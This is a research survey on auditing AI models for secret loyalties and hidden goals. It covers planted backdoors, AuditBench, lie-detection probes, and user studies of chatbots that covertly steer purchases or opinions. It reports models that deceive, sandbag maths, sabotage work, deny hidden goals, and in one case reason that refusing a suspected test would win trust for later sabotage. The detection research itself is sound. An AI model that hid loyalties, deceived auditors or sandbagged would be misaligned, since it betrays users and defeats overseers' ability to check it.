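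A fourth model, which Lamerton and Roger had trained less carefully, was easier to detect. It showed the loyal behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the real principal politically, including 9 of 17 conversations about one of them. Some of the 19 may be the screening model's mistakes, and Lamerton and Roger think the true total is closer to 13 than 19. An auditor whose list of suspects omitted the real principal might still have noticed something wrong when testing a similar politician, though a careful maker would leave fewer such clues.

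### Reading the training data

Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the models, and the inspector did not need to know the principal. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on mostly ordinary conversations, with a small minority of planted ones. Even auditors who knew the principal got a revealing answer from these models at most once in 30 tries with any technique. The researchers then gave another AI model 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked it, without mentioning loyalties or politicians, to rate how concerning each one was.

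| Planted share of the data | Conversations with the highest concern rating | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are small, and two of the three alarms in the last row were false. But a person can read three conversations in a few minutes, and a planted conversation shows both the behaviour and who benefits from it. The auditor learned neither from questioning unless they already knew the beneficiary's name.

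The method probably did well partly because the planted conversations encouraged violence and sabotage. Conversations where an assistant recommends replacing a pump would look like ordinary customer service, and an inspector would have to compare many of them to notice that they favored one brand. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also warns that harmless-looking data can pass on a trait even after filtering, and that a maker could split the planted material between stages of training so that neither part looks suspicious. The owner of an unbranded robot faces a more basic obstacle, because the maker would have to hand over the data.

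It is uncertain how far these results apply to the strongest current models. The experiment used one politician and models that were small even when Lamerton and Roger trained them, and 20 or 30 trials are too few to distinguish small differences from chance. The loyalty was also fragile, since it appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in Lamerton and Roger's own tests. They think a maker with more resources could do better. Auditors could also do better with more time and better tools, which other experiments have given them.

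### Auditors who are not told what to look for

In 2025 Anthropic described a blind game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of researchers. The objective was to exploit errors in the program that scored the model's answers during training, so the model did not serve any outside principal. Three of the four teams identified the objective.

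Anthropic's researchers later replaced the teams with an AI investigator that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single run found the objective only 13% of the time. The investigator tended to stick to an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. It relied heavily on the training data and the internal activity, which members of the public who talk to a chatbot can't access.

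A test with one hidden objective gives little evidence about others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in a model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations, opposition to AI regulation and a "secret loyalty", which was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four versions of each, 56 models in all, by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

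Sheshadri and colleagues' AI investigator did not know which behaviour it was looking for. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. When they announced the project in March 2026, the investigator succeeded in about 37% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in more than half with the best tools. They later found a fault in the training data for some of the models, retrained them and repeated the experiments. The corrected success rates are 35.5% with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a helper model to write up to 100 varied openings, which the model being tested continues outside the chat format.

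Secret loyalty was one of the hard behaviours to detect. A model that flatters everyone does so in nearly every conversation, so the investigator soon sees it. A preference for Russia's interests appears only when the conversation turns to certain policies, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary prompting often failed to bring it out. A chatbot's bias towards one brand of pump would likewise go unnoticed if nobody asked it about washing machines.

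In another behaviour from the collection, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting, and none of the tools that examined the model's internals helped. When it had a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, on two versions of the model. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then made the same claim, and the praise appeared.

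This is encouraging for an auditor who doesn't know whom a machine favours, because the name came from the model itself. Lamerton and Roger used a similar technique and found nothing until they knew the principal. Differences in how the researchers trained the models may explain this. The number of attempts may also explain it, since Lamerton and Roger used only ten prompts for each technique.

The investigator's success rate also varied widely between models. It was lowest, at 22.2% across all the tools, for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had undergone the stronger training against admitting it. With these models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of the tested models a model with a real hidden behaviour would resemble.

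### Looking inside the model

The five white-box tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried gave the investigator limited help. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against admission, they lowered it by nearly four points. With one tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. This tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

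The tools sometimes worked very well. One was an "activation oracle", a second model that describes the audited model's internal activity in words. The investigator recognised one model's opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with this tool, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. In other cases a tool produced good evidence but the investigator drew the wrong conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis about a hidden behaviour is easier than thinking of the right one. A list of suspects would at least give the investigator hypotheses to check.

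Good results with these tools may be partly due to how researchers make their test models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained the same harmless quirks into a small model by several methods. The quirks were equally strong in the models' behaviour, but they were much easier to read with activation oracles after some methods than others. A maker who wanted to hide a loyalty would presumably choose a method that made the loyalty hard to read.

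Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, took a different approach and taught models to describe themselves. They made hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known behaviour. One of their examples is a deceptive car mechanic that plays down safety problems. They then trained a small add-on to the weights that made each variant state its own behaviour, and attached it to models it had never encountered. An investigator with this add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. (The corrected AuditBench figure for the best earlier tool is 58%, so the real lead may be smaller.)

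The method requires access to the weights, and the suspect model must descend from the same original model as the variants. When Shenoy and colleagues tried the method on a copy of the model from Anthropic's blind game, it revealed 16 of 52 planted habits but never the objective behind them. An auditor could therefore learn that a robot condemns sound pumps without learning who benefits.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes a way to test a model for hidden behaviour without finding the condition that activates it. The method briefly trains the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small part of it. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form picks it up more readily than one that doesn't. Kane, Jiao and colleagues first tried this on five pairs of models, where one model in each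 pair misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten questioning techniques failed to distinguish the models in each pair, but the brief training distinguished them in all five.

Kane and colleagues' method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original, using examples that only had to be related to the hidden behaviour, though none of the seven behaviours was secret loyalty. The auditor still has to guess roughly what the behaviour is and find a suitable comparison, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. But it would suit an auditor who suspects favouritism and does not know what triggers it.

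### When the auditor knows who would be harmed

Sometimes an auditor knows whom a model may be working against, even without knowing whom it works for. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or writing faulty code, and two were harmless. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations like those it would hold before a real release. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

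The agent's reports pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged scores across thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated misbehaviour. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A low average score is therefore poor evidence against a loyalty that a machine rarely acts on.

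Treutlein and colleagues' task was easier than a real search for a secret loyalty because they had not trained the models to hide the sabotage and the auditor knew the likely victim. Even so, one saboteur was sometimes cautious. When someone demanded that it deploy another model without permission, it considered in its written reasoning whether the demand was a test, noted that refusing might win trust for later sabotage, and refused. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists models' ability to recognise tests among the main problems for audits of behaviour. Staged visits to a repair robot have the same problem.

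### Working through a list of suspects

Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that a secret loyalty has a weakness most other hidden faults lack, because it has to favour somebody in particular. An auditor can therefore list likely beneficiaries, which isn't possible when looking for misbehaviour that arose by accident. The auditor can then put the model in situations where each beneficiary has something to gain, and repeat the test with other names as matched controls.

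The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates the number of possible principals for a leading AI model. It counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials of certain governments and the heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to the training systems makes the total 500 to 2,000. The essay calls both numbers "tractably small".

Lamerton and Roger's results allow a rough test of that claim. Suppose an auditor asks 50 questions about each suspect, and the true principal's name produces a loyal answer 18% of the time and every other name 6% of the time, which is about what they found. If the auditor flags any name that produces at least nine loyal answers, the true principal is flagged a little over half the time. With 25 suspects, the chance of flagging anyone innocent is only about 6%. With 2,000, the auditor would flag about five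 innocent suspects on average, though a second round of questions would clear most of them.

The number of names is manageable, but the 18% came from audits in which the researchers also knew the activation condition. Without it, the names were much harder to tell apart. An auditor who has to guess the condition must try each name in many situations. Testing 25 suspects in 20 situations each, with 20 automated conversations per situation, takes 10,000 conversations, about five times as many as in Treutlein and colleagues' audit. A large company could afford that. For 2,000 suspects the total is 800,000, and the audit could still fail if the right situation is not among the 20. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately broad set of possibilities, and suggest starting with the likeliest suspects.

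White-box methods might shorten the search. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes looking for signs that a model gives one person or organisation a special role in deciding what to do. These signs may be hard to distinguish from the model's extensive ordinary knowledge of famous people and governments. An auditor could also use Kane and colleagues' method, training copies of the model on blatant favouritism towards each suspect in turn to see which version it learned most readily. That would take 25 short training runs instead of thousands of staged conversations, but the method is still untested for finding loyalties.

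The list of principals to test is the weak point when the maker is unknown. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes who might tamper with a developer's model, including foreign states, insiders and terrorists, and the access and skills each would have. The maker of an unbranded robot doesn't need to tamper with it and can make it loyal to anyone, including a small firm that would never appear on a list of 25 high-priority principals. When the AI company is known, its head is an obvious name to try, as Elon Musk is for Grok, but nobody knows who heads the company behind an unbranded robot.

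A commercial motive again leaves the auditor fewer possibilities to test, because the auditor can guess both which names to try (the firms whose pumps fit the washing machine) and in what situation (an ordinary recommendation). Running a matched control with each firm's name would take a handful of visits if the favouritism were strong, or a few hundred if it were slight.

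## Lie detectors that need no suspect

An auditor would not need a list of suspects if they could compare a machine's statements with what it internally represents as true. The repair robot's log allows this comparison, but language models keep no such log, so researchers look for indirect signs that a model has just lied. Some detectors ask the model further questions, while others, called probes, examine its internal activity.

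### Follow-up questions

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built an early lie detector that people can use on a model someone else controls. They guessed that a model that had just lied would answer later questions, even ones unrelated to the lie, differently from a model that had told the truth.

The tester asks the model 48 yes-or-no questions after the suspect statement, recording each answer and rewinding the conversation before asking the next. Some questions mention lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some are about simple facts, and some have no right answer, including one in an invented language. A standard formula called logistic regression then gives each answer a weight, adds up the weights and uses the total to estimate the probability that the statement was a lie.

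To set the formula's weights, Pacchiardi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 either to lie or to be truthful about questions it could normally answer, then trained the formula on 70% of the resulting 1,280 lies and 1,280 truths. The tester doesn't need access to the model's weights or to know the right answer or who made the model. However, the tester must be able to rewind the conversation, which is possible with many chatbots but probably not with a household robot.

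The usual measure of such detectors is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC was above 0.99 on new topics and at least 0.94 on four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie. It fell to 0.76 in 52 role-plays where lying would help the model reach a goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. When models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, it was 0.42, worse than guessing. The sales role-plays are the most like the washing-machine pump case, and an AUC of 0.76 is too low to justify accusing anyone.

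An AUC also doesn't determine the number of false alarms, which depends on the score above which the tester chooses to raise the alarm. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the right cut-off differed between some experiments. Finding the right cut-off requires examples already labelled as lies or truths, which the owner of an unbranded robot doesn't have.

### Probes

At each word, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. To find the probe's weights, the tester needs examples that differ only in honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used pairs in which the model gives the same answer, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after being told to be accurate and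 once after being told to be inaccurate. The tester then scores thousands of ordinary chatbot replies and sets the cut-off so that only 1% of them exceed it. This requires access to the model's internal activity, so the maker has to cooperate or publish the model's weights.

In 2024 Anthropic tried a similar method on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The researchers built the probe from the model's activity as it answered "yes" or "no" to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe reached an AUC above 0.99, although the researchers used no information about the trigger or the misbehaviour to build it. They left open whether deception that nobody planted would be as easy to detect.

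Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on simple facts and reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026) and found a mistake in how the published code set the cut-off. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

### Models trained to lie

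Most of the lies in these experiments came from models that had just been told to lie. A maker is more likely to train the lying into the weights, and detectors have done much worse on models trained this way. *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers both kinds of lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, follow-up questions and linear probes did little better than guessing in many of its settings. EleutherAI, a research group that tested detectors in a lie-detection contest, found that each of its five linear probes gave reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

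Cooney and colleagues compared the two sorts of lie. They first had 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion weights, lie about trivia that the models answered correctly when asked neutrally. The detectors generally worked better on more capable models. Then they trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One assumed every user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender.

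The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A fourth detector, an AI model that read the suspect model's written reasoning as well as its answers, scored 0.82 on the trained models. It scored this well partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The maker of an unbranded robot doesn't have to show the robot's reasoning.

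A simpler approach is to show the model its own statement again and ask whether the statement is true. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of a 2025 comparison by Anthropic researchers, reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88 for this method across five settings. Models trained to lie could still recognise their lies when asked separately. The researchers also tried to make the models more honest, and further training on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%.

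Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on simply asking by training models to classify their own lies, using about 200,000 examples from 12 settings (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*). The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with no extra training. Models also did better when the question attributed the lie to another AI. An owner would need only a second conversation to try this, but a maker could train the robot to condemn the same pump in both conversations.

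### Larger probes

The best probes of 2026 combine both designs. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained them on up to 152,980 conversations of 28 kinds, about half containing a lie (*Telling FIBS*, 2026). Most of the lies contradict something earlier in the same conversation or a well-known fact. After the suspect statement, the tester adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The largest probes read several layers and many words at once.

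Hollinsworth and colleagues first tested these probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task alongside the user's. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read the agents' actions. They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' collection. The eighth was trained to steer business customers who asked about computer chips towards renting from an invented company, Bird Labs. It did so in 158 of 159 test conversations with business customers and never with users of the free service.

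An interrogator asked each model whether it had a certain goal, sometimes its real one and sometimes one it lacked. The table shows how many of the false denials two methods caught when the cut-off allowed at most 2% false alarms. The second method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it was truthful, not its internal activity.

| Hidden behaviour | Caught by probe | Caught from yes/no probabilities |
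|---|---|---|
| Steers business customers to Bird Labs | 94% | 89% |
| Promotes itself over rival models | 17% | 43% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 42% | 7% |
| Gets maths wrong in English on purpose | 5% | 6% |
| Median of all eight models | 40% | 39% |

Bird Labs and self-promotion are the behaviours most like selling a maker's own pumps. The probe did very well on one and badly on the other, and nobody could have predicted which from the behaviour alone. The yes/no probabilities did about as well as the probe overall, which is useful because a maker can supply them without sharing the weights.

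These tests needed suspects, because the interrogator named the goal each time. If an auditor asked once about each of 25 possible principals, a detector with median performance would flag the real one 40% of the time and would have a 38% chance of flagging at least one innocent party.

A detector that checked the robot's ordinary statements would avoid this problem. Suppose it caught 40% of the repair robot's lies and flagged 2% of its honest statements. If the robot lied in 3.5% of visits, 1,000 visits would produce about 33 alarms, 14 of them real. A second repairer who checked only flagged visits would need 6 checks for a 95% chance of finding a lie, compared with 85 if they chose visits at random. It would take about 180 visits to produce six alarms. If the robot lied once in a thousand visits, only about one alarm in 50 would be real, but the number of checks needed would still fall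 from 2,995 to 152.

### Falsehoods that no researcher planted

Hidden goals planted for an experiment may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Casademunt and colleagues therefore studied models whose developers had already trained them to withhold facts. Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen3 often refuse to discuss subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests, or say false things about them. They sometimes answer correctly, which shows they have the knowledge.

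The researchers chose 90 questions on 12 such subjects, and used an uncensored American model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. They then tried to get these facts out of two Qwen3 models. One method that worked was to drop the chat format and have the model continue a text that contrasted a censored AI with an unbiased one. Another was to put 16 truthful answers about unrelated subjects before the question. They also trained the models on general examples of honesty, which raised the share of facts that the smaller model gave over ten answers to each question from 26% to 73%. The training examples didn't mention the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model.

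Making the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed the hidden flattery in AuditBench but made these models less honest. Evidently, techniques that work on one kind of concealment can't be relied on for another. No method removed every falsehood, but having the model complete a text and giving it truthful examples also worked well on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

The lie detectors also did well. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, it identified falsehoods almost as accurately as the uncensored model. Asking it to confess in the same conversation was less reliable, and the smaller of the two models confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Linear probes did as well as the first method on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

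Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same questions on six models, and their probes had an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. They tested the probes only on answers that an AI judge had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded half-truths, which would be harder to classify.

In both studies the researchers knew who had made the models and which subjects to ask about. An auditor without that knowledge could ask about hundreds of subjects, have the model judge its own answers separately, and look for contradictions. If they clustered around one government's sensitive subjects, or one firm's pumps, they would be a clue to the principal.

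### Deception without a lie

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a misleading truth, because the machine represents the statement as true. A sales bias can easily take this form. The Bird Labs model's training instructions were to make natural recommendations and not to invent prices, and it could mention other companies. A customer could therefore lose money without being told anything false about chips. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught the model's denials of its goal, but they say they do not aim to detect misleading truths.

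An omission gives a detector even less evidence, because a robot that recommends a new pump without mentioning the blocked filter has said nothing about the filter. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests asking the model whether it answered as the user would have wanted if the user had known everything the model knew. The reply is a statement that the detector can test. If the model says "yes" and the detector registers a lie, the original answer left something out. The owner could also ask whether there is a cheaper repair, without having to guess who made the robot. Both questions work only if the robot represents the cheaper repair.

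The hardest case is a sincere machine, such as a repair robot whose manufacturer trained it to class half-worn pumps as failed. Only the manufacturer is deceiving anyone, and a perfect lie detector would correctly find that the robot is not lying. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognised that a maker could escape their detector by erasing the relevant knowledge from a model or by filtering its training data. They thought this would be difficult and expensive, because the training data of a model trained on much of the web will include facts that contradict a conspiracy theory. That is reassuring for a subject like Tiananmen Square, but the web contains little about how worn a particular pump can be before it needs replacing, and the robot may know only what its manufacturer taught it.

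A model can also be sincere in some conversations and not in others. When the Bird Labs model denied its goal to users of the free service, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than the false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different character for those users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested only the free service would conclude that the model was honest, although the same model, with the same weights, was steering businesses to Bird Labs.

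The model that got maths wrong on purpose may have been another case of this. Hollinsworth and colleagues found signs that it didn't represent itself as having the goal when someone only asked about it. Once the conversation included an example of the model getting maths wrong on purpose, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. An auditor might likewise show the repair robot its past recommendations before asking whether it favours anyone. This would not help with a robot that sincerely believes half-worn pumps have failed.

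### What a machine believes

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know to be lies, which requires knowing what the model believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet establish this well enough. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model says something because of the effect it will have on someone's beliefs. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned a reflex, like an opossum playing dead.

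Role-play is another difficulty. In one test from MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real. When they asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

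A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise afterwards. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A researcher who counted Gemini's claim to be Qwen in the first case as a lie, because it gives its real name in other conversations, would probably be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues had similar trouble labelling their own examples, and about 25% of the labels changed when another AI model reviewed them with all the relevant information. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises the more basic difficulty that nobody has worked out how a description of a model's intentions relates to a description of its computations.

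Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by ignoring intention. In their clearest examples, the truth appears in the conversation, for instance when a tool returns one result and the model gives the user another. The repair robot whose log contradicts its screen is one such case. Smith and colleagues accept that known falsehoods are easier to study than deceptive intent, but point out that role-play and changed beliefs complicate the study of both.

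Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of each belief in tasks that didn't ask about it. Their better gender models acted on the hidden belief in 78% of new situations where it was relevant, and their maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. These results are good evidence that the beliefs were real. The evidence is also partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers can include a lie in a test only if some method has already revealed the belief behind it. A model that hid its beliefs from every method would therefore never appear in a test.

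How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. The weak hope would be enough for the owner of the washing machine, since an alarm is a reason to have the pump tested and that test doesn't depend on any theory of belief. Clearing a robot of suspicion requires the strong hope, which Cooney and colleagues consider far out of reach. Suppose one robot in five has a hidden loyalty, and a detector flags 40% of false denials and 2% of true ones. When a robot denies having a loyalty, an alarm raises the chance that it has one from 20% to 83%, while silence lowers that chance only to 13%.

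## Studies of how people respond

Most owners have no lie detector and must judge for themselves what a machine tells them. Researchers have studied how people do this by asking them about imaginary robots, watching them use a slanted chatbot for a few minutes, and following them for weeks.

### Whom people blame

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three short stories, written to match Danaher's three kinds of deception. In one, a care robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years ago. In another, a cleaning robot in a rented holiday house secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot in a shop complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, and a worried co-worker gets someone else to take over.

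Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They could also name anyone else they thought had been deceptive.

| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Named someone besides the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 22.7 | 62.4 | 21.4% |
| Hidden camera | −74.6 | 78.3 | 80.1% |
| Complaint of soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 24.7% |

Of the 161 people who read about the hidden camera, 111 named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. The story doesn't say who arranged the filming, so participants probably picked whoever seemed most likely to want it. That is a reasonable guess in a rented house, but if the manufacturer had been secretly collecting the footage, it would have escaped most of the blame.

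These opinions are about stories that tell the reader what the robot is doing, so they don't show whether a real guest would find the camera. There was also only one story for each kind of deception, so the approval of the lie to Maria may reflect sympathy for her. People would surely approve less of the same kind of lie if it were told to sell someone a pump they didn't need.

*Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) tested whether people apply the ordinary idea of lying to robots. In the story, a hotel receptionist called Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so Ken tells a guest that the manager is not in the hotel. Some of the 333 participants read that Ken was a person and others that Ken was a robot. In both versions, 92% said that Ken lied. In a variant, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so the statement was true. There, 75% said the human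 had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human.

People are evidently willing to call a robot a liar. But the story gave participants Ken's thoughts, which are the hardest thing to establish about a real machine, and described the robot as able to make its own decisions. The blame question also covered only Ken, not the hotel or the programmers, so the result doesn't show that participants would excuse a maker.

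### What users notice

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had people make a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a GPT-4 shopping assistant, which had secret instructions to favour one product without lying. About 39% of participants didn't notice the steering. Reversing its direction would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who noticed the steering.

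Favouritism should be fairly easy to spot when there are only two products, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants each choose from a catalogue of 5,495 e-books. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

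The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. If participants had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
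| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the unlabelled persuading chatbot reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when the chatbot hid its intent. The difficulty was in noticing the bias, since people who did were good at identifying the favoured books, with scores of 80% and 68%.

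The chatbots seldom needed to lie. Fabricated claims were only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. The tactics that best predicted success were warning about the other books and describing them flatly. A lie detector would have had little to detect, but the length of the descriptions was a simpler clue. The persuading chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and 29 more when it was hiding its intent. One shopper is unlikely to notice this, but an investigator with hundreds of conversations could compare word counts to find which publisher's books got longer descriptions, without knowing who had paid for them.

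The participants risked very little because the book was free. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead, those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After they learned which books were sponsored, about five percentage points fewer wanted to keep them. People may be more careful before paying £200 for a motor. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports that chatbots can also do harm in more personal matters. In its emotional scenarios, 42.3% of participants moved towards a harmful option after talking to an agent with a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral one.

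People can also notice a product without recognising it as an advertisement. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. For some participants, the chatbot worked brands into its answers. Between 67% and 88% of them noticed products or brands, depending on the version, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. Participants found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers with none. When the researchers added a "Sponsored" link below the answers, about half of the people shown the link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot about the advertisements, but its answers would be unreliable if it served a hidden principal.

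### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments ended within about an hour, and the participants had no history with the chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other users kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

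Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

Participants detected something, but only slightly. On five-point scales, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher than users of the ordinary one rated theirs for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it just as much. These averages don't measure how many people noticed, since one participant in eight giving a rating one point higher would produce about the same result. The ratings also don't show whether anyone realized that the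 chatbot was arguing about basic income in particular. The participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which probably made them more alert than ordinary users.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had raised the subject with only a third of the users it was meant to persuade. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the target group still never encountered the subject. The arguments the chatbot did make were also weak. A typical conversation contained 54 words that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and users who heard the arguments more often were no more persuaded.

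A repair robot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up the washing machine, because the owner has already asked about it. The book experiment is therefore a better guide to commercial steering than the political one, although it lasted only one session. Neither experiment shows what happens when the same machine recommends its maker's products for months and the customer can compare the results.

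### Telling people what the machine is for

The simplest disclosure is that the user is talking to a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults, each of whom had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when there was no notice and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI. The label failed even though nearly everyone remembered it, probably because it told them nothing new. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. (Labels on written messages do no better. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which it made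 no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer.)

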